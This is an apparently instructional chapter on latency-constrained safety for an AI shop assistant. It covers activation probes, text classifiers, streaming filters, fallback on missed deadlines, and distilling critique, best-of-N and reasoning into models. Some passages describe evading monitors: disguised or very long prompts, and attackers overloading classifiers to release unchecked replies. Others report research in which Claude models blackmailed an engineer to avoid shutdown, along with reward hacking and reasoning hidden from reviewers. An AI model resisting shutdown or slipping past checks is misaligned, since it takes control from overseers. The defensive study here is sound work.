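For example, suppose three points in a conversation have scores of −4, −4 and 3. Their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the conversation is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.06, compared with 2.7 under equal weights. Low scores at the opening therefore add little loss, provided that the probe detects the harm later. If the conversation is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. This large loss for a confident false alarm suits streaming, where a single alarm ends the reply.

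On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe alone missed fewer harmful replies than the smaller of Anthropic's two classifiers and nearly matched the larger. It did best with smoothing, weighting, and activations from every layer. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them for escalated conversations, with weights of 0.55 for the probe's score and 0.45 for the classifier's.

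### Google's probes

Google also uses probes in its products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the prompt. The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

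The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed more on harder cases than on average. When another model had rewritten harmful requests to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues achieved a lower overall error than either method alone by sending about 8% of prompts to the language model, though the error bars are wide.

Google's cascade relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and runs the language model only for scores in between. Anthropic's cascade sends everything above the threshold for a second check, so the probe never blocks a reply by itself. This gives more protection against false alarms, but Google's rule saves more computation during an attack.

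Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. Kramár and colleagues instead average over windows of ten tokens and take the highest result, which reduced the misses to 3%. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much compute. The probes were applied only to prompts, so these results don't show how well the same design would stop a reply partway through.

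### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

Companies without access to activations can use small text classifiers, some of which don't need a GPU. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained several on word and character frequencies and timed each on one request at a time. Accuracy here is the F1 score on attacks from the same sources as the training data.

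| Classifier | Hardware | F1 on familiar attacks | Delay | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Ordinary processor | 0.964 | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | Ordinary processor | 0.968 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 0.960 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GPU | 0.974 | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

The support vector machine, which draws a boundary between harmful and harmless word patterns, would take up less than 1% of the shop's half-second before the first token. LightGBM is cheap to run on an ordinary processor but no faster than the GPU models, so avoiding a GPU doesn't guarantee a shorter wait. Airbnb's small language model has a median latency of 35 milliseconds, in the same range as LightGBM and the GPU models.

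These classifiers rely on vocabulary, and they failed when it changed. The support vector machine caught only 27% of attacks from five sources that weren't in its training data. A cascade with Mamba-130M behind LightGBM didn't solve the problem, because LightGBM gave 72% of the unfamiliar attacks such confident "harmless" scores that they never reached Mamba-130M. When Mamba-130M checked all of the attacks, it caught 97.5%, but the accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test, too many for any shop to accept.

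A fast filter can also add mistakes. Majhi and colleagues found that putting a keyword filter in front of LightGBM cut the average delay from 49 to 32 milliseconds but lowered the F1 score on familiar attacks from 0.968 to 0.909. A team should therefore run the larger classifier on a random sample of the traffic that the filter approves, after delivery, to find out what the filter misses.

### Models that read the policy

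Most classifiers learn a policy from labelled examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, of 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a text as input and reason about whether the text breaks the policy. The shop could write a rule about medical advice and apply it the same day.

This flexibility takes time. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens per second, its verdict takes four seconds, which is longer than the shop can delay the first word. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and lower effort gives faster answers, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than the reasoning model.

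OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner. For topics such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner reviews it. In some cases the review runs asynchronously, so the user gets the reply quickly and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds a problem. By then the user may have read part of an unsafe reply. For image and video generation, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and can block it in real time.

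In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute, adding 19% to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI often starts with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. An asynchronous review uses as much computation as one that the user waits for, so the operator still has to buy the hardware.

The delivery company DoorDash uses a similar arrangement to check messages between people. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the company replaced a costly system that relied entirely on language models. Across millions of messages a day, fast internal models now handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the ones that need more judgement.

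### Harmful text that the user has already seen

If the server shows text before checking it, the user may read the text before the server can block it. Microsoft offers an asynchronous filter whose warning can come up to about 1,000 characters late. At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, which the shop streams in five seconds. Most of the shop's replies would be nearly finished by the time the warning arrived.

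If a check flags text that is already on the screen, the application can remove it, but the customer may have read or copied it. A voice product can't take back a spoken sentence, and a program may already have acted on the reply. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because a card number would already be on the screen when the scan found it. False alarms are also more annoying when the check runs late, since the customer sees a harmless answer disappear halfway through.

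Even a check after every token can come too late, because the classifier may detect the harm only after harmful text has appeared. When Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked reply at the point where their classifier would have stopped it, 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts had already produced harmful text. In a separate test with human attackers, an error in the serving software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would have missed the fault. The shop should measure how much text reaches the customer's screen after the classifier flags a reply.

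### Chunks that are too short to judge

Checking output in small chunks reduces the delay, but each chunk may not contain enough evidence for a classifier to judge it. For example, "Mix the two and leave them overnight" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, and those words alone are not enough to tell which. A harmful passage can also be split between two chunks.

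The usual remedy is to give the classifier the whole conversation so far, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Without caching, the classifier would have to reprocess all the earlier tokens with each new chunk. For the shop's 2,000-token prompt and fifteen chunks of 20 tokens, that adds up to 32,400 tokens per reply. With a KV cache, it would process each token only once, for a total of 2,300.

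More context doesn't help if the decisive words haven't arrived yet. The server could start with small chunks and hold back more text when the score begins to rise. Most customers would then see a smooth stream, and only those with borderline replies would notice a pause. This works better in a chat window than in a phone call, where a pause in the middle of a sentence sounds like a fault.

### When the check misses its deadline

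A classifier can be overloaded or offline, so the operator has to decide in advance what the server does when no verdict arrives in time. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if its filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes unfiltered, and an error message in the filter results shows that the check didn't run. A customer that would rather withhold such replies has to look for that message and block them in its own software, but it can't withhold text that has already streamed to the user.

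If a product gets a million requests a day and sets the deadline at the check's 99th-percentile latency, about 10,000 checks a day will miss it. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, releasing the unchecked replies lets through an average of one harmful reply a day, while withholding them denies about 9,999 customers a harmless reply. The operator should release the replies if the check is for politeness, but withhold them if it is for weapons instructions, because one failure there could outweigh any number of annoyed customers.

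That calculation assumes that missed deadlines happen at random. An attacker who can overload the classifier, or send it text that takes unusually long to process, can make it miss the deadline on the replies that most need checking. If the system releases unchecked replies, the attacker can bypass the filter. Operators should watch for sudden rises in missed deadlines and limit how many unchecked replies any one account can receive.

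Running the check alongside the model reduces the problem, because the shop's 100-millisecond check then has about half a second to finish before it delays the reply. With a cascade, if the second stage is late, the server can fall back on the first stage's scores, releasing the replies scored as only slightly suspicious and withholding the rest. An activation probe is especially useful for this, because it runs on the same hardware as the main model and produces a score for every token, even when the separate classifier is offline.

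## Training the behaviour into the model instead

A classifier can block a bad reply but can't write a better one. Methods that improve the reply itself, such as drawing several candidates or reasoning first, make the customer wait. A developer can instead run the slow method before deployment and train the model to produce its results directly, which researchers call distillation. The shop's assistant then shows its first word after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 6.5 seconds, the same as without the slow method. The shop can generate the training data at the half-price batch rate.

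### Critique and revision

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model on the rewritten answers, without the drafts or criticism. In a second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human ones in reinforcement learning.

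The shop couldn't run this procedure live. The draft would take 6.5 seconds, a 150-token critique 3.5 and the first token of the rewrite another 0.5, so the customer would wait 10.5 seconds for the first word.

Anthropic still trains on rewritten answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They generated conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude answered with extra instructions in its prompt. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and rewrote the answer.

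Training Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of these conversations cut its rate of misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas from 22% to about 1%. When the researchers skipped the final rewrite, the rate fell only to 19%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the rewrite, which would take too long in a live chat product.

### Instruction prompts

Training can also replace a long list of instructions in the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this technique, called context distillation, using a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The trained model did about as well without the prompt as the original did with it on many but not all of the tests.

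The easiest version is to generate the training replies with added instructions, then delete the instructions before training. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on dilemmas similar to those in their test. Training on about 10,000 well-behaved replies generated without added instructions reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies generated under instructions to be open, respect rules and leave final decisions to people reduced it to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the second.

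A newer version matches probabilities instead of finished text. In the method of Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, a student model writes a reply without the instructions. A teacher, which can be a frozen copy of the same model, then reads the instructions, the prompt and the student's reply, and computes its own probabilities at each position. Training reduces the average, over all positions t, of

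KL(student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y_<t))

where c is the instructions, x the prompt and y_<t the reply so far. Suppose a customer asks for an address change, and the student opens with "Sure" 70% of the time and with a question about identity 30% of the time. If the teacher's figures are 20% and 80%, the divergence at that token is 0.58, and training pushes the student towards asking the question. Because the student practises on its own text, it learns to correct the mistakes it actually makes. The older method trained it on the teacher's text.

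The table gives the share of 500 test questions each model answered correctly. The medical questions are multiple-choice, and the safety task is to classify harmful content.

| Model | Test | No instructions | Instructions in the prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
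| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The newly distilled models outscored the prompted ones in all six comparisons, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from practice on similar questions, because the training and test questions came from the same datasets. Training took only 50 steps of 128 examples each. In similar experiments on maths and simple games, scores on a general test of instruction-following fell by at most 0.6 points.

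A distilled model can perform worse if the original instructions come back. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, adding the instructions again lowered accuracy and often overturned answers that the model had got right without them. This happens because training controls only how the model behaves when the instructions are absent. Adding a penalty for behaving differently with and without the instructions reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by 7.2 percentage points on average. The problem is a risk for a company that switches over gradually, since an old program may keep sending the instructions for months.

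### Best-of-N as a training target

The simplest way to distil best-of-N is rejection sampling, in which the developer generates N replies to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and fine-tunes the model on it. Best-of-N follows the same procedure without the fine-tuning (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, work from the exact probability that best-of-N returns a reply y:

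π_BoN(y) = π(y) × p≤(y)^(N−1) × Σ [p<(y)/p≤(y)]^(i−1), summed over i = 1 to N

Here p<(y) is the chance that a random reply from the original model π scores lower than y, and p≤(y) is the chance that it scores no higher. The sum corrects for drawing the same reply more than once. In the earlier example of curt and helpful replies, the helpful reply has p≤ = 1 and p< = 0.9. With N = 6, its probability is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵), or 47%, as before. For long replies, which rarely repeat, the sum is close to N.

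Apart from that sum, the formula is the exact solution π∗ when the reward is the logarithm of a reply's rank and β = 1/(N − 1). That reward is −4.6 at rank 0.01, −0.7 at 0.5 and −0.1 at 0.9. The target therefore puts much more weight on avoiding bad replies than on choosing between good ones. Sessa and colleagues suspect this makes it harder for the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Training can approach this target from two directions. Imitating the winners of best-of-N minimises KL(π_BoN ‖ trained model), which makes the model cover everything the target might produce, sometimes too broadly. Minimising KL(trained model ‖ π_BoN) concentrates it on the target's likeliest replies, at the risk of losing variety. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two. In the practical version, J-BOND, each training step runs as follows:

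1. For each prompt, the current model writes one reply, and a slowly changing copy of it, the anchor, writes two.
2. The reward model scores all three, and training makes the better of the anchor's replies more likely.
3. The current model's own reply earns −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both of the anchor's, and 0 otherwise. Training makes penalised replies less likely and also limits how far the model moves from the anchor.
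4. The anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way, such as 2%, towards the current model's.

For an average reply, the penalty of −2.77 gives the same expected reward as the exact formula. A reply of rank 0.5 loses to both of the anchor's replies a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −2.77/4 = −0.69, which is log 0.5.

The gains compound because the anchor moves. Taking the best of two replies from a best-of-2 model is equivalent to taking the best of four from the original, and ten such rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. Google used J-BOND to train several of its open-weight models, including Gemma 1.1.

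This compounding removes the protection that a response-time limit gives by keeping N small, because training can reach the equivalent of a huge N without making anyone wait. In the experiments by Sessa and colleagues, the reward kept rising as training went on. Because of the reward hacking that Huang and colleagues analysed, a team can't rely on the reward to decide when to stop training and needs separate judges, preferably people.

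### How much of the gain survives

If the same reward model judges, a perfect copy of best-of-N has a win rate over the original model equal to its expected rank, N/(N + 1), or 80% for best-of-4. Turning this round, a trained model with win rate w is worth

w/(1 − w) samples

If the shop distils best-of-4 and the trained model wins 75% of comparisons with the original model, each of its replies is as good as the best of three from the original. The trained model keeps 25 of the 30 percentage points that best-of-4 gained over an even split.

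In theory, training a model to imitate best-of-N sampling can preserve most of its benefit. *InfAlign* shows that, among training targets with equal KL divergence from the original model, the best-of-N target comes close to the highest possible win rate. In tests on Gemma 7B, J-BOND gave a better balance of reward against KL than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did at any of four settings. Sessa and colleagues didn't compare J-BOND with best-of-N sampling at response time, so their tests don't measure how much of the benefit the trained model keeps.

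*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds how far one reply from a model trained with a related method can fall short of best-of-K sampling from the model that supplied the training data. If training compares m replies per prompt, the bound can loosen in proportion to K once K exceeds m − 1. With 17 replies per prompt, the bound for best-of-64 may be four times as loose as for best-of-16.

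Maths results give a rough idea of what one reply from a trained model is worth. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from a 4-billion-parameter one. The table shows how often at least one of K attempts was correct on four sets of competition problems.

| Problems | Model | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 64 | K = 1,024 |
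|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | Original | 32.3% | 44.4% | 56.3% | 66.8% | 89.7% | 100% |
| AMC 2023 | Distilled | 45.4% | 55.4% | 63.9% | 71.7% | 86.6% | 95.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Original | 4.2% | 7.0% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Distilled | 12.0% | 16.7% | 20.9% | 24.2% | 33.6% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Original | 3.1% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 12.4% | 29.6% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Distilled | 8.6% | 12.6% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 34.4% | 56.7% |
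| AIME 2026 | Original | 2.8% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 23.6% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2026 | Distilled | 7.4% | 11.4% | 15.3% | 18.8% | 31.2% | 56.7% |

The distilled model solved about as many of the easier AMC problems in one attempt as the original did in two, and about as many of the AIME problems as the original did in four. This comparison favours sampling because it assumes a judge that always spots a correct attempt. However, the distilled model learned from a stronger model, not from its own best replies, and it closed only 29–39% of the gap to its teacher's single-attempt score.

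With 1,024 attempts, the distilled model did worse than the original on three of the four sets and matched it on the fourth, so it had lost some useful variety in its answers. A team that distils first and later adds best-of-N for hard questions will get less from the extra samples.

In the Reddit test described earlier, PPO training also matched the reward of the best guided decoding method without slowing the replies.

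Distillation and live sampling can also work together. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of distillation makes a model only as good as best-of-N from its starting point. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) instead keeps best-of-N at deployment and trains the model to do well under it. This suits overnight jobs, where nobody needs streaming. But in the *InfAlign* analysis, the best training targets for best-of-2 or best-of-4 are not the best for a single reply. An operator who trains for best-of-4 and then drops to one reply at busy times would probably have done better to train for one.

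### Reasoning

A developer can distil reasoning into direct answers by letting the model reason at length, deleting the reasoning and training on the prompts and final answers. This works only if the model can learn to reach the answer without the intermediate steps. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 extra passes through the network before the answer begins, and each pass can build on the results of earlier ones. Training cannot fit every calculation of that length into a single pass.

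The shop's rule that an address change needs proof of identity is a good candidate for training into the model, since the model only has to recognise one kind of request. Calculating a refund for three items bought with two discount codes is a poor candidate, because training on answers without the reasoning may teach the model to guess a plausible amount. The shop can compare direct answers with reasoned ones for each type of question, and keep reasoning on for the types where they differ.

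Some behaviour does carry over to fast models, as with GPT-5 Instant's improved handling of acute distress. Kutasov and colleagues used training examples that contained no hidden reasoning, but the visible answers explained why one course of action was better than another. A short visible explanation is a useful compromise for a product that streams. A forty-token explanation would add 0.8 seconds to the shop's complete reply without delaying the first word.

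Deleting the reasoning also removes a record that people can check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That is encouraging for anyone who wants fast direct answers, but Lindsey's team at Anthropic worries that bad behaviour will become harder to catch by reading what a model writes. A developer who distils reasoning away has a greater need for activation probes, which don't depend on written reasoning.

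### When training pays for itself

If training costs F dollars and saves s dollars per reply, it pays for itself after F/s replies. At the standard price of Claude Opus 5.5, best-of-4 generates three extra 300-token replies, which cost 900 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.018. A $200,000 training project would therefore pay for itself after about 11 million replies.

The $200,000 is an illustrative figure for data, staff, computing and testing. The table applies it to other methods and assumes that the trained model costs the same per token and behaves equally well.

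| What training replaces | Saving per reply | Replies to break even | Time at 50,000 replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 150-token critique and rewrite | $0.028 | 7 million | 5 months |
| 1,000 reasoning tokens | $0.020 | 10 million | 7 months |
| Best-of-4 | $0.018 | 11 million | 7 months |
| Best-of-4 on the shop's own busy machine | $0.0022 | 92 million | 5 years |
| 1,500 tokens of instructions, not cached | $0.006 | 33 million | 22 months |
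| 1,500 tokens of instructions, cached | $0.0006 | 333 million | 18 years |

The first row includes the cost of rereading the conversation for the critique and the rewrite. The fourth row uses the shop's own cost of $2.42 per million output tokens with 32 replies in progress. On a lightly loaded machine, the extra candidates cost almost nothing, so training might never pay for itself. The last row assumes that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price.

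The break-even point depends heavily on how much of the gain the trained model keeps. If the model performs only as well as best-of-2, the shop should compare it with best-of-2, which adds $0.006 per reply. The break-even point then triples to 33 million replies.

Training costs also recur if the shop moves to a new base model every six months and has to repeat the project. It then needs about 61,000 replies a day to recover the cost each time. Computing may be a small part of the bill. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe fixes that took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, which costs a few dollars. If cheap methods and automated testing bring the whole project down to $20,000, training recovers its cost relative to best-of-4 after 1.1 million replies.

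None of this accounts for the time customers spend waiting. Best-of-4 prevents the shop from streaming responses no matter how few customers it has, so training may be worth the money even if the savings on tokens never cover its cost.

### Cached prompts and adapters

The table gives a strong financial case for leaving instructions in the prompt and caching them. The shop can also change a returns policy in a prompt within minutes, while new weights need training, testing and a careful release.

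Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens in each of the shop's prompts are fixed instructions. Processing them takes about 0.1 seconds on two H100s running at their 16-bit peak speed, and caching removes nearly all of that time. But their keys and values must still be read at every decoding step. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, 1,500 tokens take up about 0.5 gigabytes of cache. If the software reads them separately for each of 32 replies, that takes about 2.3 of the 20 milliseconds per token. Some serving software can read a shared beginning once for the whole batch, which takes much less time.

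A company that serves many customers from one model has a further reason to avoid changing the weights, since one customer may want formal replies and another jokes. A small adapter for each customer is a compromise. In the common design, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays fixed and the server uses

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts. If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the adapter's rank is 16, B and A together have 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. Adapting four such matrices in each of 80 layers takes 84 million parameters, or 168 megabytes at 16 bits. A hundred customers' adapters then take up 17 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies of the shop's model would take 7,000.

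Reading one adapter adds about 0.025 milliseconds to a decoding step on two H100s. If all 32 replies in a batch use different adapters, the adapters add 0.8 milliseconds per token, and a 300-token reply takes about a quarter of a second longer. Real software adds some overhead to that minimum. The operator can avoid the delay by merging an adapter into the weights, but the merged model serves only one customer. An adapter usually changes the keys and values, so customers with different adapters can't share a cached prompt.

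Testing is likely to be the larger cost. An adapter trained for a friendlier tone could also weaken the model's refusals, so the operator has to repeat its safety tests for each adapter. If those tests cost $2,000 per customer, testing for a hundred customers costs as much as the whole training project in the table. Prompt instructions need testing too, but faulty ones are easier to trace and withdraw.

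### Whether trained behaviour carries over

A live procedure such as best-of-N runs on every new request, whereas a trained model has to apply what it learned to situations its developers didn't foresee. Kutasov and colleagues saw this fail in several ways. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, which had been enough for chat products but didn't prepare the models to act as agents with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in one fictional dilemma when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. A shop that renames its assistant and lets it issue refunds changes both conditions, so it should repeat its tests afterwards.

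Training directly on cases like the test was especially misleading, because a model can then score well and still misbehave in other situations. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from the training examples that model misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey judged in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

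Other training carried over much better. Training on 3 million tokens of advice on users' dilemmas worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and gave better results on a separate automated audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of this material targeted blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

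What a model learns from examples can depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of their behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if those documents described different specifications. A company that reuses old training examples on a new base model therefore can't assume they will have the same effect.

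Chen, Wen and Kirchner report a more hopeful result for known problems. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten failures already had public tests, which makes them easier to address than a failure nobody has thought to measure.

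The two sets of results are consistent if explanations and variety help a model to generalise and narrow drilling does not. Kutasov and colleagues concluded this, although they don't fully understand why their methods work. The shop can reasonably use trained behaviour for tone and common policy questions, but it should also keep a live check where a single failure would be serious.

### Withholding bad code suggestions

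Companies have tried both a separate filter and training for code completion, in which an editor suggests the next piece of code while the programmer types. A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the program has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to show anything.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes a filter that an outside researcher found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. The filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Such a filter takes almost no time to run, so response time alone is no reason to replace it.

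Cursor, which makes a competing editor, chose to train its Tab model to withhold bad suggestions, because the model already understood the code far better than a small filter could. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

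so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. At 40% the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. A model that has learned to stay silent also saves the time and tokens of writing a suggestion that a later filter would discard.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. If they had previously accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

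Cursor could do this because it had an unusual amount of feedback. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or reject a suggestion almost at once. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Deploying each version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. In two hours, Tab received about 33 million requests. At 50,000 requests a day, the shop's assistant would need almost two years to receive that many, and few customers say whether a reply was good.

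A filter is still easier to adjust, because moving its threshold from 15% to 25% means changing one number, while Cursor would have to change the reward and train again. Training also makes the choice of reward matter more, because it changes what the model writes to increase that reward. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the programmer's code. Cursor's full reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

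## Choosing a combination and testing it under load

Most products combine several methods. The shop's assistant could use a trained-in tone, a cached returns policy, a classifier and some reasoning, but together they would have to fit within the half-second to spare before the first token and the two seconds after it. The team needs to decide the order in which to add methods and test how they perform together on a busy server.

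### A procedure

1. Fix the limit as a percentile for each part of the wait, and work out how much time the existing system leaves unused.
2. Train in behaviour that is common and stable, if there is enough traffic to repay the cost. Rules that change every few weeks belong in a cached prompt.
3. Add checks that run alongside generation, so that they delay the user only when they finish late or flag something.
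4. Spend the remaining time on the requests that need it, such as refunds.

Training and parallel checks come early because they use almost none of the spare response time. Better training also means fewer requests need slower methods.

Some findings would justify a different order. If the trained model fails in situations its training examples didn't cover, and reasoning fixes those failures, the team should spend its time on reasoning before paying for more training. If a single failure could cause serious harm, the check must be in place before launch, however far training has progressed. A product with little traffic may never recover the cost of training, so prompting and sampling come first. Sampling also comes early when nobody reads the reply as the model writes it.

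### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods for the shop's assistant. The middle columns are for a machine working on 32 requests at once, and the idle column is for a single request. All replies have 300 tokens, and the rows with several candidates exclude scoring time. "8B" means a separate model with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | First visible text | Reply complete | Complete on an idle server | Tokens generated and other work |
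|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in behaviour, sampling rules or activation probe | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | 4.2 s | 300 |
| Speculative decoding | 0.5 s | 5.5 s | 2.0 s | 300, plus rejected drafts |
| Prompt classifier, alongside | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | 4.2 s | 300; 8B reads 2,000 |
| Guided decoding, one parallel reward pass per token | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | 4.2 s | 300; 8B reads 2,300 |
| Steering vector, with slow software | 0.5 s | 8.0 s | 5.7 s | 300 |
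| Reply held in 20-token chunks for checking | 1.0 s | 6.6 s | 4.3 s | 300; 8B reads 2,300 |
| 25 reasoning tokens | 1.0 s | 7.0 s | 4.5 s | 325 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 0.5 s | 8.9 s | 4.2 s | 600 |
| Guided decoding, ten candidates per token | 0.5 s | 11.4 s | 6.5 s | 300; 8B scores 3,000 |
| Best of four for each 25-token block | 1.6 s | 13.7 s | 4.4 s | 1,200; 8B scores 48 blocks |
| Check of the finished reply | 6.6 s | 6.6 s | 4.3 s | 300; 8B reads 2,300 |
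| Draft, critique and rewrite | 10.5 s | 16.4 s | 10.7 s | 750 |
| Best-of-4 | 13.7 s | 13.7 s | 4.4 s | 1,200; 8B scores 4 replies |
| 1,000 reasoning tokens | 20.5 s | 26.5 s | 16.4 s | 1,300 |

A typical request should show its first text within 1.0 second and finish within 8.5 seconds, to leave room for slower ones. The first seven rows meet both limits. But holding the reply in chunks and reasoning for 25 tokens each take nearly the whole half-second, so the shop has time for only one of them per request.

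### Combinations for four products

A voice assistant should start speaking within two seconds. At the shop's speeds, a 15-token first sentence is ready after 0.8 seconds and a 100-millisecond check brings that to 0.9, leaving 1.1 seconds for transcription and speech synthesis. Saying the sentence at 150 words a minute takes about 4.5 seconds, long enough for the model to generate 225 more tokens. That leaves time for the server to check the second sentence or for the model to reason about an account change. Best-of-N on the whole reply would leave the caller waiting in silence, so a voice assistant should use a trained model for a short, safe opening and run the slower methods while the opening is being spoken.

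For the shop's chat assistant, training covers tone and common policies, and the returns policy stays in the cached prompt. A classifier checks the prompt while the model generates the reply, and an activation probe monitors the reply, so most customers see text after 0.5 seconds and a complete reply after 6.5 seconds. For requests to change an address or issue a refund, the model first generates 25 reasoning tokens, and the reply starts after 1.0 second. If these requests make up a tenth of messages, the model generates less than 1% more tokens overall. A shop that buys tokens through an API can't run a probe, so it would hold the reply in chunks instead and leave out the reasoning.

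A coding agent that makes twenty calls of 200 tokens each takes about 90 seconds at the shop's speeds. Adding 1,000 reasoning tokens to every call would raise the total to more than eight minutes, while adding them only to the plan and the final review would raise it to 130 seconds. The agent can also write four versions of the final patch and keep one that passes the project's tests, so it doesn't need a reward model to choose between them. If one call in twenty draws four candidates, the average batch grows from 32 to about 37 and each token takes 6% longer. The agent should wait for the safety check to finish before taking any action it can't undo.

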